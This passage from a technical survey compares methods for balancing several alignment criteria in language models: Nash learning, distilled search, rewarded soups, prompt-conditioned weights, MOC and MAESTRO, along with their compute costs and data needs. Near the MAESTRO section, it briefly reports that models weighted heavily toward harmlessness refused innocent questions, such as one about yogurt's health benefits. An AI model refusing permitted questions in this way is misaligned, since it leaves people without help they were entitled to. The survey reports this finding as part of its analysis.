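The server uses this formula only when the groups' rewards differ enough. It calculates a fairness index of 1/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the rewards divided by their mean. If the index is at least 0.9, the server uses the plain average instead. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.3 give an index of 0.80, but 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.92.

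This threshold probably explains why the adaptive method often performed almost the same as plain averaging. In the tests that rewarded a model for predicting each country's distribution of survey answers, the index was usually about 0.99, so the adaptive weights would rarely have applied. In one test on ranking the answers, the adaptive method raised the average score from 0.58 to 0.61 but lowered the worst-served country's score from 0.47 to 0.45. These results offer only weak support for adaptive weights, although Srewa and colleagues conclude that their method improves fairness without sacrificing performance. The experiments used one small model and only multiple-choice questions.

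### Training directly on pairwise preferences

All these methods assign each response a score or an implicit reward, which forces the responses into a single order. A population's preferences may not fit a single order. Suppose that 60% of people prefer P to Q, 80% prefer Q to R, and 70% prefer R to P. Ordinary reward-model training gives Q the highest score, even though most people prefer P to Q, because Q's average win rate is 60%, compared with 45% for each of the others.

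Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues review, instead treats training as a game between two models. Each model's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response to the other's. The aim is to find a model that no rival can beat more than half the time. In the example, this model answers P half the time, Q a third of the time and R a sixth of the time. Against a rival that always answers P, its losses from answering Q cancel its gains from answering R. For real language models, training approaches such an equilibrium through self-play, where the model competes against versions of itself. A KL penalty keeps the model near the reference model.

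Nash learning also guarantees a minimum average utility relative to the best possible. Suppose each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in utility multiplied by a number s, so that a larger s means more consistent choices. Halpern and colleagues report that, for large s, the best possible average utility is at most about s/2 times what Nash learning achieves. No method that uses only one comparison per person can guarantee a better ratio. For standard reward-model training without a KL penalty, the worst-case ratio is at least about s and may grow as fast as s². With a KL penalty, the guarantee for Nash learning still holds relative to the best model that is no farther from the reference model than the trained one.

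This guarantee is optimal but not strong. If s is 10, the approximate bound allows the model's average utility to be as low as a fifth of the best possible. The guarantee also assumes that everyone's utilities share the same scale and that everyone is equally consistent. It covers only the average, so it doesn't protect minorities. If one response beats every other by 51% to 49%, Nash learning without a KL penalty always returns it.

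### Distilling a search

Distillation trains a model to imitate the outputs of a slower procedure. Son and colleagues ran RMOD on 16,000 prompts with 16 candidates per block, then fine-tuned the reference model with three passes over the chosen responses. At RMOD's measured speed, generating that many responses of the maximum length would take about 37 hours on one graphics processor, but the developer only has to do this once.

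The distilled model was compared with models trained by reinforcement learning on the average of two rewards and by DPO on combined labels. The win rates come from the same GPT-4o test used for RMOD.

| Method | Worst-case win rate | Worst-case reward | KL divergence | Seconds per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% | 1.27 | at most 27.7 | 3.28 |
| Distilled RMOD | 57.9% | 1.00 | 8.48 | 0.32 |
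| Combined-reward reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 0.78 | 336.08 | 0.32 |
| Combined-label DPO | 52.8% | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The distilled model kept most of RMOD's advantage in win rate. The standard error of each difference is again about 2.2 percentage points, so the distilled model's 5.1-point lead over DPO is probably real, but its 3.3-point lead over reinforcement learning could be due to chance.

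The three fine-tuned models had very different KL divergences from the reference model. DPO barely changed the model, with a divergence of 0.5 in Son and colleagues' main comparison. Its low win rate may be due to weak training, and a smaller β or more training might have improved it. Reinforcement learning changed the model far more. Its divergence was 336 over responses of at most 256 tokens, so the new model gave its chosen tokens, on average, more than three times the probability that the reference model gave them. Such a large change risks losing abilities the reference model had, although the experiment didn't measure this. A stronger KL penalty might have given a similar win rate with far less change.

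The comparison therefore shows only that these particular settings of reinforcement learning and DPO either gained little for how far they diverged from the reference model or hardly diverged at all. Showing that distillation is better in general would require tuning all three methods to similar divergences. The comparison also doesn't show that the worst-case weights helped. Son and colleagues didn't distil the equal-weight search, which did almost as well as RMOD, and a model distilled from it might have done as well as the one distilled from RMOD. The results come from one dataset and one 2-billion-parameter model.

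### When the compromise has to change

The main objection to a fixed compromise is that adding a criterion or changing the weights requires new training. One training run may not be enough, because a new weight doesn't always have the intended effect. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of AIME answers over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and it changed clearly only at 0.25. Changing the weights had more predictable effects when the length reward counted only for correct answers, but that required redesigning the reward.

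Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that retraining for nonlinear rules, such as the worst-case rule, takes especially large amounts of computation. One of their methods splits a nonlinear problem into a series of easier problems that use ordinary weighted sums. Building on this, they propose an almost training-free method that combines models already tuned for individual criteria. *MPO* (2025) also combines tuned models, instead of training on a combined reward or with MaxMin-RLHF. Changing the weights takes little computation with these methods, but adding a new criterion still requires a model tuned for it.

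Shapira and colleagues also suggest preparing a small portfolio of models that includes, for any combining rule in a wide range, at least one model close to the best available. People can then compare actual models instead of choosing an abstract rule in advance. The portfolio works for changes the developer anticipated, but not for a criterion that none of the models learned.

Another option is distillation, which lets the developer change the weights in the search, inspect some of its responses, and fine-tune only when the results look right. This still requires generating a new training set, and a new criterion also requires a new value function. When the compromise rarely changes, a fixed model has the advantage that the developer can test the exact model everyone will use. If different users need different trade-offs, the developer can instead train one model that accepts the weights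 as an input.

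## Fine-tuning one model for adjustable trade-offs

A developer could train a separate model for every weight vector, but the number of models grows quickly with the number of criteria. With weights in steps of 0.1, two criteria require 11 models and three require 66. In 2023 and 2024, researchers proposed three designs that need fewer models: averaging the parameters of a few specialist models, stating the requested trade-off in the prompt, and computing the model's parameters from the criterion weights. Work from 2026 builds on these designs and tests how well the resulting models follow the requested trade-off.

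### Averaging specialist models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, use reinforcement learning to fine-tune one specialist per criterion, then average the specialists' parameters:

θ = w₁ × θ₁ + w₂ × θ₂ + …

Here θ₁ is the full list of the first specialist's parameters and w₁ is the weight of its criterion. If a parameter is 0.30 in the helpfulness specialist and 0.50 in the harmlessness specialist, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give 0.35. The result is a single model the same size as each specialist.

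Averaging parameters can fail badly because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b will multiply it by 4 if a = b = 2 or if a = b = −2. The average of these two networks has a = b = 0, so it always outputs zero. Averaging works much better when the networks' parameters are close together. Networks with parameters (2, 2) and (2.2, 1.9) multiply the input by 4 and 4.18, and their average multiplies it by 4.095, almost exactly halfway between.

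Rame and colleagues therefore explicitly assume that the averaged model scores at least as high on every criterion as the weighted average of the specialists' scores. If two specialists score (9, 1) and (1, 9), the model that averages them equally should score at least (5, 5). This is plausible when all the specialists start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it during fine-tuning. They prove that the assumption approximately holds in a simplified setting with quadratic rewards, and note that it fails for networks trained from scratch.

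In their summarisation tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, averaging two specialist models did about as well as training a separate model for each of several weight vectors. They measured the area between each method's trade-offs and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. Averaging was slightly worse on news articles (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

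Averaging models can work poorly even when they share a starting point. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, trained models at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, with the remaining weight on harmlessness. They then averaged neighbouring models for the weights in between. At 0.9, the average of the models for 0.8 and 1.0 scored much lower on helpfulness than a model trained directly at that weight. One possible reason is that they averaged the two matrices of each LoRA adapter separately. As with a and b in the tiny network, multiplying the two averages does not give the average of the original products. They trained each model only once, so chance may also have contributed.

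A variant called Bone Soups trains its specialists on mixtures of the criteria, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) found that the range of trade-offs Bone Soups offers collapsed with mixtures of 60% and 40%, the setting its designers recommend. Specialists trained on such similar mixtures may differ too little for averaging them to produce much variety.

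### Putting the request in the prompt

SteerLM (2023) and Rewards-in-Context (2024) train a model to respond to scores in its prompt. The developer labels existing responses with their scores, then trains the model to reproduce each response from the question and those scores. For example, a prompt might start with "helpfulness 8, harmlessness 3". After training, the user writes the scores they want in the prompt. Rewards-in-Context can also start from a weight vector, which it converts into target scores using the known range of each reward.

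This approach needs only supervised training, which is simpler than reinforcement learning, but the model mainly learns to imitate its data. If few training responses score 9 on both criteria, the model may not produce such a response when asked for one. It may also learn the quirks of the reward models that supplied the labels. When Lee and colleagues rescored responses with reward models that no method had trained on, Rewards-in-Context scored far below methods based on reinforcement learning.

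Directional preference alignment (2024) replaces the target scores with a direction, which specifies the relative importance of the criteria. The user therefore doesn't have to know which scores are attainable.

Writing the weights in an ordinary model's prompt is less effective. *MATO* (2026) reports that this gives high scores but a poorly spread set of trade-offs. Lee and colleagues found that it barely changed the responses. A model they had trained to follow weights covered a range four to five times as wide, even on a pair of criteria it had not been trained on. Only one criterion in that pair was new, though, because the training pair also included helpfulness.

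### Computing the parameters from the weights

Conditional language policies (2024) keep several versions of some of the model's parameters and mix them according to the weight vector. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) places these parameters in the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. According to Lin and colleagues, the method trains k + 1 models for k criteria and merges them into one for use. The merging resembles a rewarded soup, but training optimises the mixtures themselves instead of relying on separately trained specialists to combine well.

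Panacea (2024) builds the weights into a LoRA adapter. It writes the adapter as a sum of simple matrices, each multiplied by a number:

change in parameters = σ₁ × M₁ + σ₂ × M₂ + …

Panacea adds a set of matrices to each layer it adapts and multiplies each matrix by a number. Some of these numbers come from the user's weight vector, so raising the weight on harmlessness strengthens the corresponding matrix in every adapted layer. During training, Panacea draws many weight vectors and maximises the average weighted reward. PARM applies a similar idea to a reward model.

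### One Model for All

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, introduced multi-objective control (MOC), which puts the weights in the prompt and trains with reinforcement learning. Each training step has five parts:

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts and gives each a weight vector from a fixed list, which runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1.
2. The model reads the weights and the prompt, and writes a response.
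3. The reward models score the response on every criterion, and the trainer normalises the scores.
4. The trainer calculates how to balance a high weighted reward against closeness to the requested weights.
5. It updates the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits the size of each change.

The objective is

maximise: c₁ × (weighted reward) − c₂ × max(0, D − 0.1)

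where D is the mean squared difference between the normalised scores and the requested weights. If a user requests (0.5, 0.5) and the scores are (1.5, 0.5), D is 0.5 and the penalty applies. If the scores are (0.7, 0.7), D is 0.04 and it does not.

The numbers c₁ and c₂ sum to one, and the trainer chooses them to make the combined update as small as possible. With exact gradients, the update then improves both parts of the objective, or is zero if no update can improve both. Exact gradients would take too much computation, so MOC uses an approximation that He and colleagues present as an upper bound. The last step of their proof drops a division by a probability, which makes the expression smaller, so the proof doesn't establish the bound.

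Rearranging the objective shows how the penalty gives the user control. While it applies, the weight that training actually puts on a criterion is roughly

requested weight − c₂ × normalised score

For the user who requested (0.5, 0.5) and got scores of (1.5, 0.5), setting c₂ to 0.3 makes the actual weights 0.05 and 0.35. Training therefore pushes the model towards the second criterion, which had the lower score. An ordinary weighted sum would keep both weights at 0.5.

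The same formula can turn a small positive weight into a negative one. Because MOC's normalisation gives an average response a score of 1, a user who gives harmlessness a weight of 0.1 gets an actual weight of 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. Training then pushes the model to be less harmless, although the user may only have meant that harmlessness matters little.

He and colleagues mainly used Llama 2 7B and also tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They measured control with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the results are in the same order as the requested weights and about 0 when the order is random.

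| Method | Kendall's tau, average | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1.00 | 14.18 | 10.22 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.85 | 6.69 | 9.26 |
| Separate model per weight vector | 1.00 | 6.77 | 9.05 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.98 | 6.10 | 8.91 |

MOC's lead in hypervolume is large for humour and helpfulness but only about 10% for harmlessness and helpfulness. The comparison slightly disadvantages the separate models, which covered only five weight vectors, compared with 11 for the other methods. In a test with Qwen2.5, removing the penalty lowered tau from 0.96 to 0.56 and hypervolume from 10.9 to 6.3. Control was weaker with three criteria, where average tau was 0.66 for MOC and 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context.

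MOC can be trained on one 48 GB A6000 GPU because it updates only an adapter and stores the model's parameters at reduced precision. He et al. say training requires computation comparable to ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward, but they don't report the training time.

### Landing on the requested trade-off

A model can offer excellent trade-offs and still give users the wrong ones. Suppose three models return these scores for helpfulness and harmlessness:

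| Requested weights | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (9, 1) | (7, 7) | (6, 1) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (7, 7) | (9, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 9) | (1, 9) | (1, 6) |

The hypervolume, measured from (0, 0), is 53 for both A and B because it depends only on which points a model reaches, not on which user gets each one. But B gives a lopsided answer to the user who wants balance. C adjusts correctly to each request, but its answers are worse and its hypervolume is only 20.

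Kendall's tau detects B's mistake, but it depends only on the order of the results, not the distances between them. If A answered the equal-weight request with (8.9, 1.2) instead of (7, 7), its tau would still be 1, even though the user asked for balance and got something close to an extreme. MOC's score of 1.00 therefore shows that its results come in the right order, but they could still be far from the trade-offs users requested.

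An extreme result for (0.5, 0.5) can still maximize the weighted sum, however. In an example from He and colleagues, a simulated fisherman has 200 turns to catch fish or gather wood and succeeds half the time at either, so any division of the turns yields about 100 items. With equal weights, every division has a weighted total of about 50, so 100 fish and no wood is as good as 50 of each. With weights of 0.6 on wood and 0.4 on fish, gathering only wood gives 60, while gathering 60 wood and 40 fish gives 52. Agents trained on the weighted sum accordingly tended to neglect one of the two goods, while MOC's results stayed close to the requested proportions.

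Whether the extreme is a failure depends on what the weights mean. If they are exchange rates, equal weights mean that the user would give up one point of harmlessness for one point of helpfulness, so an extreme may be a perfect answer. If they describe the desired balance of the result, the extreme is a failure. With exchange rates, a developer can check whether any user would do better by requesting different weights. Model B fails this check because the user with equal weights gets a total of 5 but could get 7 by requesting (1, 0). With a desired balance, the developer has to measure how far the result is from the request.

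### Choosing which weights to train on

A model can also perform poorly on some requested trade-offs because it rarely trained on them. If 10% of the weight vectors drawn in training are difficult, a change that loses one point on those and gains one point on the rest still raises the average by 0.8 points. Lee and colleagues found that drawing mostly balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness the range of trade-offs collapsed. Drawing weights near the extremes restored that range.

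Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts the draw during training. It puts an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" in the prompt and trains with PPO on the weighted reward. Before each update, it tests the model on a small batch and shifts the draw towards weight vectors with low weighted scores. On BeaverTails, a set of questions that are often harmful, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the criteria, MAESTRO did better than the earlier designs:

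| Method | Hypervolume | Lowest weighted score | GPU-hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 9 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 19 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 20 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 20 |

Lee and colleagues did not test MOC. Like training for the worst-served group, MAESTRO may waste effort on cases that are simply hard to satisfy.

Even exact control over a score is of limited use if the score is a poor measure of the criterion. On another dataset, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, but a different reward model, not used in training, penalised them.

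### Who sets the weights

Letting users choose the trade-off is clearly appealing when the choice affects only them, as with humour or length. Rame and colleagues argue that fixing the trade-off before training leaves the decision to engineers and makes it less transparent. But they warn that personalisation can reinforce people's biases and narrow the information they see, so they favour allowing it only within limits. Tsoi and Dönmez point out that a user can reduce harmlessness to get unsafe answers, and they see deciding which trade-offs to offer as a question of governance.

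Some criteria conflict so rarely that users don't need a setting to trade them off. In one human-rated dataset that Tsoi and Dönmez studied, helpfulness and correctness favoured different responses in only 2.7% of pairs, and training improved both at every weight. Users do have to choose between helpfulness and brevity, which conflicted in 77% of pairs.

An operator can require a minimum weight on harmlessness, but this doesn't guarantee a minimum level of harmlessness. A model given a harmlessness weight of 0.4 may still produce harmful responses. The operator therefore has to test responses at the minimum weight or block unsafe responses separately.

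When people have to share one answer, they need a fair way to choose it, even if a model can show them what each choice would produce. Suppose a city publishes a single guide to a disputed policy, and half the residents want weights of (0.9, 0.1) while the other half want (0.1, 0.9). An adjustable model could write a good guide for either half, but that gives the city no reason to publish one rather than the other. Averaging the weights to (0.5, 0.5) is itself a choice of how to combine preferences, and the resulting guide may still be an extreme one. The residents could instead vote on finished guides or protect whichever half is less satisfied.

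## Computational costs compared

Serving several criteria requires computation for four things: training before the first answer, generation and scoring for every answer, and updates when criteria are added or reweighted. Fine-tuning uses nearly all of its computation for training and updates, while best-of-K uses most of its computation for generation and scoring. Which method uses less overall depends on how many answers the system gives before its criteria change.

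### Formulas for the four costs

Let L be the length of the returned response in tokens, K the number of candidates, B the block length and G the number of criteria. One unit of generation or scoring is the computation the language model needs to process one token. A scorer needs s units per token, where s is roughly the scorer's size divided by the language model's. The scorers in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* ranged from 66 million parameters for judging sentiment to 7 billion for judging mathematical reasoning.

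Best-of-K generates K × L tokens, and each of the G reward models processes all of them. Block search also generates K × L tokens, because it runs L/B rounds of K × B tokens each. The block length B therefore affects only how often the search stops to score. Token steering generates only L tokens, but every reward model has to process each one.

For training, R stands for one reward model, V for a value function (including the sample responses it learns from), C for a learned combiner and T for fine-tuning the language model. "Waits" is the number of times generation has to wait for a score.

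| Method | Training | Generation | Scoring | Waits | Change: new weights; new criterion | Models held | Cached tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | GR | KL | sGKL | 1 | 0; R | 1 + G | KL |
| Block search | GR + V | KL | sKL | L/B | 0; R + V | 2 | L + (K − 1)B |
| Token steering, G reward models | GR | L | sGL | L | 0; R | 1 + G | L |
| Token steering, one reward model | GR | L | sL | L | 0; (G + 1)R | 2 | L |
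| Learned combiner with best-of-K | GR + C | KL | sGKL | 1 | C; R + C | 1 + G | KL |
| Rater jury with shared basis | R | KL | sKL | 1 | almost 0; R | 2 | KL |
| Fine-tuning, fixed compromise | GR + T | L | 0 | 0 | T; R + T | 1 | L |
| Fine-tuning, adjustable | GR + T | L | 0 | 0 | 0; R + T | 1 | L |

The formulas omit the arithmetic for combining scores, which is negligible for most of these methods. For a jury, "new weights" means fitting a new rater, and "new criterion" means retraining the basis. A single steering model takes about as much computation to train as G separate models, because each training step processes a batch of comparisons for every criterion. Adding a criterion also means retraining the model on all the criteria.

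If one network scores all G criteria at once, the compute for scoring need not grow with G. The block-search row is for a single value function with G outputs, like RMOD's, and best-of-K could use a reward model built the same way. Sharing one model through G LoRA adapters saves only memory. Karmakar and colleagues calculate that the adapters add little to the memory the model already needs, but their scoring time still grows in proportion to candidates × criteria × length.

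The last column concerns the cache, which stores the language model's intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) points out that the cache grows in proportion to the number of samples and their length, so parallel sampling can quickly exhaust a graphics processor's memory. Block search needs less memory if the software keeps a single copy of the text chosen so far. With 300-token responses, 16 candidates and 16-token blocks, the cache holds at most 540 response tokens, compared with 4,800 for best-of-16.

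Suppose that there are also three criteria and that s is 0.15. Generation and scoring then take 6,960 units for best-of-K and 5,520 for block search. Token steering takes 435 units with three reward models and 345 with one, and a fine-tuned model takes 300. By this count, block search takes 21% fewer units than best-of-K, but in the timings by Son and colleagues, it took more than three times as long.

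### Why token counts mislead

A graphics processor has to load the model's parameters from memory to generate each token. For a single response, loading them takes much longer than the arithmetic. Sixteen responses generated together can share each load, so they take far less than 16 times as long as one.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, tested parallel sampling with a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Taking a majority vote over 16 parallel responses, rather than generating just one, raised accuracy by nearly 10% with almost no extra delay. At 64 responses, the large cache slowed generation slightly. Having the model write one longer answer instead of voting gave similar accuracy with about a ninth of the tokens, but took 1.6 times as long.

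This discount applies only while the processor has arithmetic capacity to spare. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Parallelism Is "Free"?*, derive the limit for a standard model's feed-forward layers, which hold most of its parameters. Each parameter takes up a certain number of bytes and requires two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Arithmetic therefore takes as long as loading when

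tokens processed at once = operations per byte × bytes per parameter / 2

where "operations per byte" is how many operations the processor can perform in the time it takes to load one byte. If this is 160 and each parameter takes two bytes, the limit is 160 tokens. Ten users with 16 candidates each would reach it, and an eleventh would slow everyone down. In practice the limit can be much lower, because software often processes tokens in groups of a fixed size. He and colleagues found that reasoning from spare arithmetic capacity alone can overestimate the free range by up to 23 times.

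How long an answer takes on an idle server depends mostly on how many steps must run one after another, but on a busy server the total number of tokens matters more, since every extra candidate takes capacity from another user. A busy server could therefore reverse the ranking of best-of-K and block search, because block search reached a higher worst-case reward in Son and colleagues' tests while generating a quarter as much text.

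### Measuring the waits and the scorers

In Son and colleagues' timings with fixed weights and 16 candidates, block search took 0.50 seconds per 16-token block, while best-of-16 took 0.16 seconds to advance by 16 tokens. The extra 0.34 seconds was the pause for scoring. If that pause is the same for any block length, 32-token blocks would cut the time per 100 tokens from 3.14 seconds to about 2.1.

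Some of the pause may be avoidable. A scorer without a cache has to process the whole response so far again at every block, which multiplies the computation needed for scoring by (L/B + 1)/2. For responses of L = 300 tokens and blocks of B = 16 tokens, this factor is about ten. Blocks of equal length also help, because all the candidates in a batch are ready for scoring at the same time. *STARS* (2025) reports that fixed-size segments make a server more efficient than segments whose length depends on the model's uncertainty.

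Karmakar and colleagues report that Swiss-Knife took 0.207 seconds per token with one scorer and 0.469 with three. If every scorer takes the same time, each adds 0.131 seconds and everything else takes 0.076, so scoring accounts for about 84% of the time with three scorers. Scoring takes this long partly because the scorers run on a larger model than the one that writes the text.

The same experiment provides a check on the formulas. MOD, which combines separately tuned models, needs no reward models but requires as much computation as generating G × L tokens. With three criteria, it should take three times as long as one model. It generated 8.08 tokens per second, and the unsteered model was 3.03 times as fast.

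Methods with the same formula can still run at different speeds because of their software. Lin and colleagues timed GenARM and a version of MOD that steers a large model with small ones. Both ran three small models alongside one large model, but the MOD version took 58.98 seconds to generate 512 tokens, 22% longer than GenARM.

Several systems try to reduce this computation. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) identifies the exchange between the language model and the reward model as the major cause of inefficiency, and replaces the reward model with a small language model that already reflects human preferences. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, keep the reward model but use a small model to draft candidates. With a single reward, this cut total time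 on reasoning problems by up to 28%.

*Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* estimates early on which candidate will be best and drops the rest. If it can drop them after a tenth of the response, the cache's peak size falls by up to 90%. But the language model makes this estimate without a reward model, so a developer with several criteria would need a value function to decide which candidates to drop.

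### When fine-tuning pays for itself

Compared with search, fine-tuning pays for itself after

number of answers = training time / (time per answer with search − time per answer after fine-tuning)

At the speeds Son and colleagues report, a 300-token answer takes about 9.8 seconds with block search (RMOD), 3.0 with best-of-16 and 0.96 with a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning saves 8.88 seconds per answer compared with block search and 2.04 compared with best-of-16. If we assume training takes 100 GPU-hours (360,000 seconds), the time saved makes up for the training time after about 40,500 answers compared with block search and 176,000 compared with best-of-16.

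| Assumptions | Answers needed against best-of-16 | Answers needed against block search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GPU-hours, 300-token answers | 176,000 | 40,500 |
| 20 GPU-hours | 35,300 | 8,100 |
| 1,000 GPU-hours | 1,760,000 | 405,000 |
| 100 GPU-hours, 100-token answers | 529,000 | 122,000 |
| 100 GPU-hours, busy server | 128,000 | 37,300 |
| Distilling RMOD | 97,000 | 19,000 |

The 20-hour row may be realistic for small models, since Lee and colleagues reported that training adjustable ones took 9 to 20 GPU-hours. Larger models take longer to train, but they also take longer to generate each answer, so the number of answers needed may not rise as fast as the training time.

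The busy-server row assumes that generating 16 responses at a time fully occupies the processor. A fine-tuned model can then serve 16 users in the 3.0 seconds that best-of-16 takes to serve one, so each answer takes 0.19 seconds of processor time. The figure for block search assumes that the processor sits idle during the pauses. If the operator uses the pauses to generate text for other users, block search could take little more processor time than best-of-16. Compared with block search, fine-tuning would then take correspondingly longer to save enough processor time to make up for its training.

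The compute for distillation includes generating the training data. Running RMOD on 16,000 prompts takes about 37 GPU-hours, and the table adds an assumed ten for fine-tuning. The comparison with best-of-16 also includes eight hours for one training pass of the value function, which an operator of RMOD has already trained. The distilled model's savings offset the compute used to generate the data after about 15,000 answers. This is close to the number of prompts because generating each training response takes about as much compute as the distilled model saves per answer by avoiding a search. The 37 hours may be an overestimate, because nobody is waiting for the training responses and the developer can process many prompts at once.

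Human labels can cost far more than the computation. Lin and colleagues trained PARM for helpfulness and harmlessness on 8,000 response pairs, each with a label for both criteria. At an assumed 50 cents per label, the 16,000 labels would cost $8,000, enough for 4,000 GPU-hours at an assumed $2 each. If only fine-tuning needed these labels, it would pay for itself against best-of-16 only after 7.2 million answers. Usually both methods need them, because best-of-K's reward models are trained on the same comparisons, so the label cost cancels out. It doesn't cancel if suitable reward models already exist and the developer collects new comparisons just for fine-tuning.

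Token steering is much harder to beat on compute than either kind of search. Lin and colleagues' timings imply that a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model adds about 14% to the generation time of a 7-billion-parameter model. The same overhead would add 0.13 seconds to a 0.96-second answer. If fine-tuning to avoid this overhead took 100 GPU-hours, it would save compute overall only after about 2.7 million answers, or slightly fewer if the compute for training the reward model is included.

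### When search or steering is cheaper

A developer testing a new combination of criteria may need only a few thousand answers. For 5,000 answers, best-of-16 uses 2.8 GPU-hours more than a fine-tuned model and block search uses 12.3 more, so even a 20-hour training run would use more GPU time than it saved.

Frequent changes to the criteria also favor methods that avoid retraining, because each trained model serves fewer answers before it is replaced. Suppose a service gives 1,000 answers a day and adds a criterion every 30 days. Over those 30 days, best-of-16 uses 17 GPU-hours more than a fine-tuned model, and block search uses 74 more. Both figures are below the 100 GPU-hours needed for retraining. At 10,000 answers a day, they rise to 170 and 740 GPU-hours, so retraining every month uses less compute.

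Computational costs also depend on whether the weights or the criteria change. An adjustable model can follow new weights without retraining, but new criteria require retraining. Swiss-Knife can swap in an existing scorer almost instantly, but the developer still has to train a scorer for any new criterion. Karmakar and colleagues recommend their system when objectives change faster than a developer can fine-tune and speed is not the main constraint.

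If a company offers a model only as an online service and doesn't let customers fine-tune it, they can still use best-of-K, or a learned combiner or jury that chooses among complete responses. However, such services usually charge by the token, so best-of-16 costs the customer about 16 times as much as a single response, even if generating all 16 takes the provider only three times as long.

A developer who has a model's parameters but lacks the hardware to train it can train a smaller reward model to steer it. Judging by parameter counts, Lin and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter reward model adds about 11% to the computation for each token when it steers a 65-billion-parameter model.

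## What evidence each approach needs

To build a system, a developer needs data about responses or people's preferences, and each approach requires certain data. The developer then needs further evidence to show that the finished system works, and the kind of evidence depends on the claim. For example, a reward model can indicate that responses have become less harmful, but only members of a group can confirm that the system serves that group better.

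### Data for building each system

| Approach | Data needed to build it | Who sets the trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K, block search or token steering | Comparisons or ratings on each criterion | Someone supplies a weight vector |
| Search with the worst-case rule | The same, with scores on a common scale | Nobody, once the developer has chosen the rule |
| Learned combination | Scores on each criterion, and overall preferences about the same responses | The people who gave the overall preferences |
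| Individual rewards and juries | Comparisons with a code for each rater, about ten from each new rater, and a sample of the affected population | A voting rule |
| Training for the worst-served group | Comparisons labelled by group, or by rater if the groups are unknown | The worst-case rule |
| Fine-tuning to a fixed compromise | Comparisons or ratings on each criterion | The developer, before training |
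| Adjustable fine-tuning | Comparisons or ratings on each criterion, and a range of weight vectors that the developer can generate | Each user |

Systems that balance criteria don't require information about who the raters are, so their scores can't support claims about groups of people. Juries need at least a code that links each rater's answers, which is very easy to record.

Wu and Bodhwani point out that training can't recover answers that raters never saw, correct an unrepresentative set of raters or fix a wrong group label. Suppose every candidate answer about car-free streets proposes expanding them. Residents who oppose any expansion can only choose the least bad answer, and the data will record them as supporting it. Clicks are also weak evidence, because people engage with responses they don't endorse.

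### What sparse comparisons can't reveal

A comparison records which response a person prefers, but not by how much. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, repeated choices by one person would reveal the strength of the preference, because people with weak preferences choose less consistently. Pooling one choice from each of many people loses this information. Halpern and colleagues explain that populations with different average preferences can produce identical win rates, as in this example:

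| | Preferences | Share choosing A | Average advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | Everyone prefers A by 1 point | 73% | 1.00 |
| Population 2 | 80% prefer A by 2.36 points, 20% prefer B by 10 points | 73% | −0.11 |

A is better on average for the first population and B for the second. Collecting more anonymous comparisons of A and B would only measure the 73% more precisely. DPO has the same problem, even though it omits the reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences, and that DPO therefore can't be relied on to find the model with the highest average reward.

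*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the resulting loss as distortion, which is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the method achieves half the highest possible average utility.

For example, suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with utility differences multiplied by s = 10. A quarter of people value response A at 1 and B at 0. The rest value A at 0 and B at 0.1. B wins 55% of comparisons, so ordinary reward-model training without a KL penalty selects it. B's average utility is 0.075 and A's is 0.25, so the distortion is 3.3. If only 19.5% of people value A at 1 and the others value B at 0.05, B still wins narrowly and the distortion rises to 4.8.

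Nash learning has the best worst-case guarantee possible with one comparison per person, but its distortion can still reach about s/2 when s is large, or about 5 here. The limit grows with s because a larger s makes even slight preferences look decisive. Typical losses may be much smaller than this worst case, but the comparisons alone aren't enough to measure them.

Stronger assumptions reduce the problem. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. One comparison per person is then enough to find the response with the highest average utility, but not to show how unequally people benefit. A developer who wants to use the product rule or the worst-case rule therefore needs either two comparisons from each person or one graded comparison, which also records how much better the preferred response is. Halpern and colleagues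 also mention asking people to pick the best of three responses and recording how long they take to answer.

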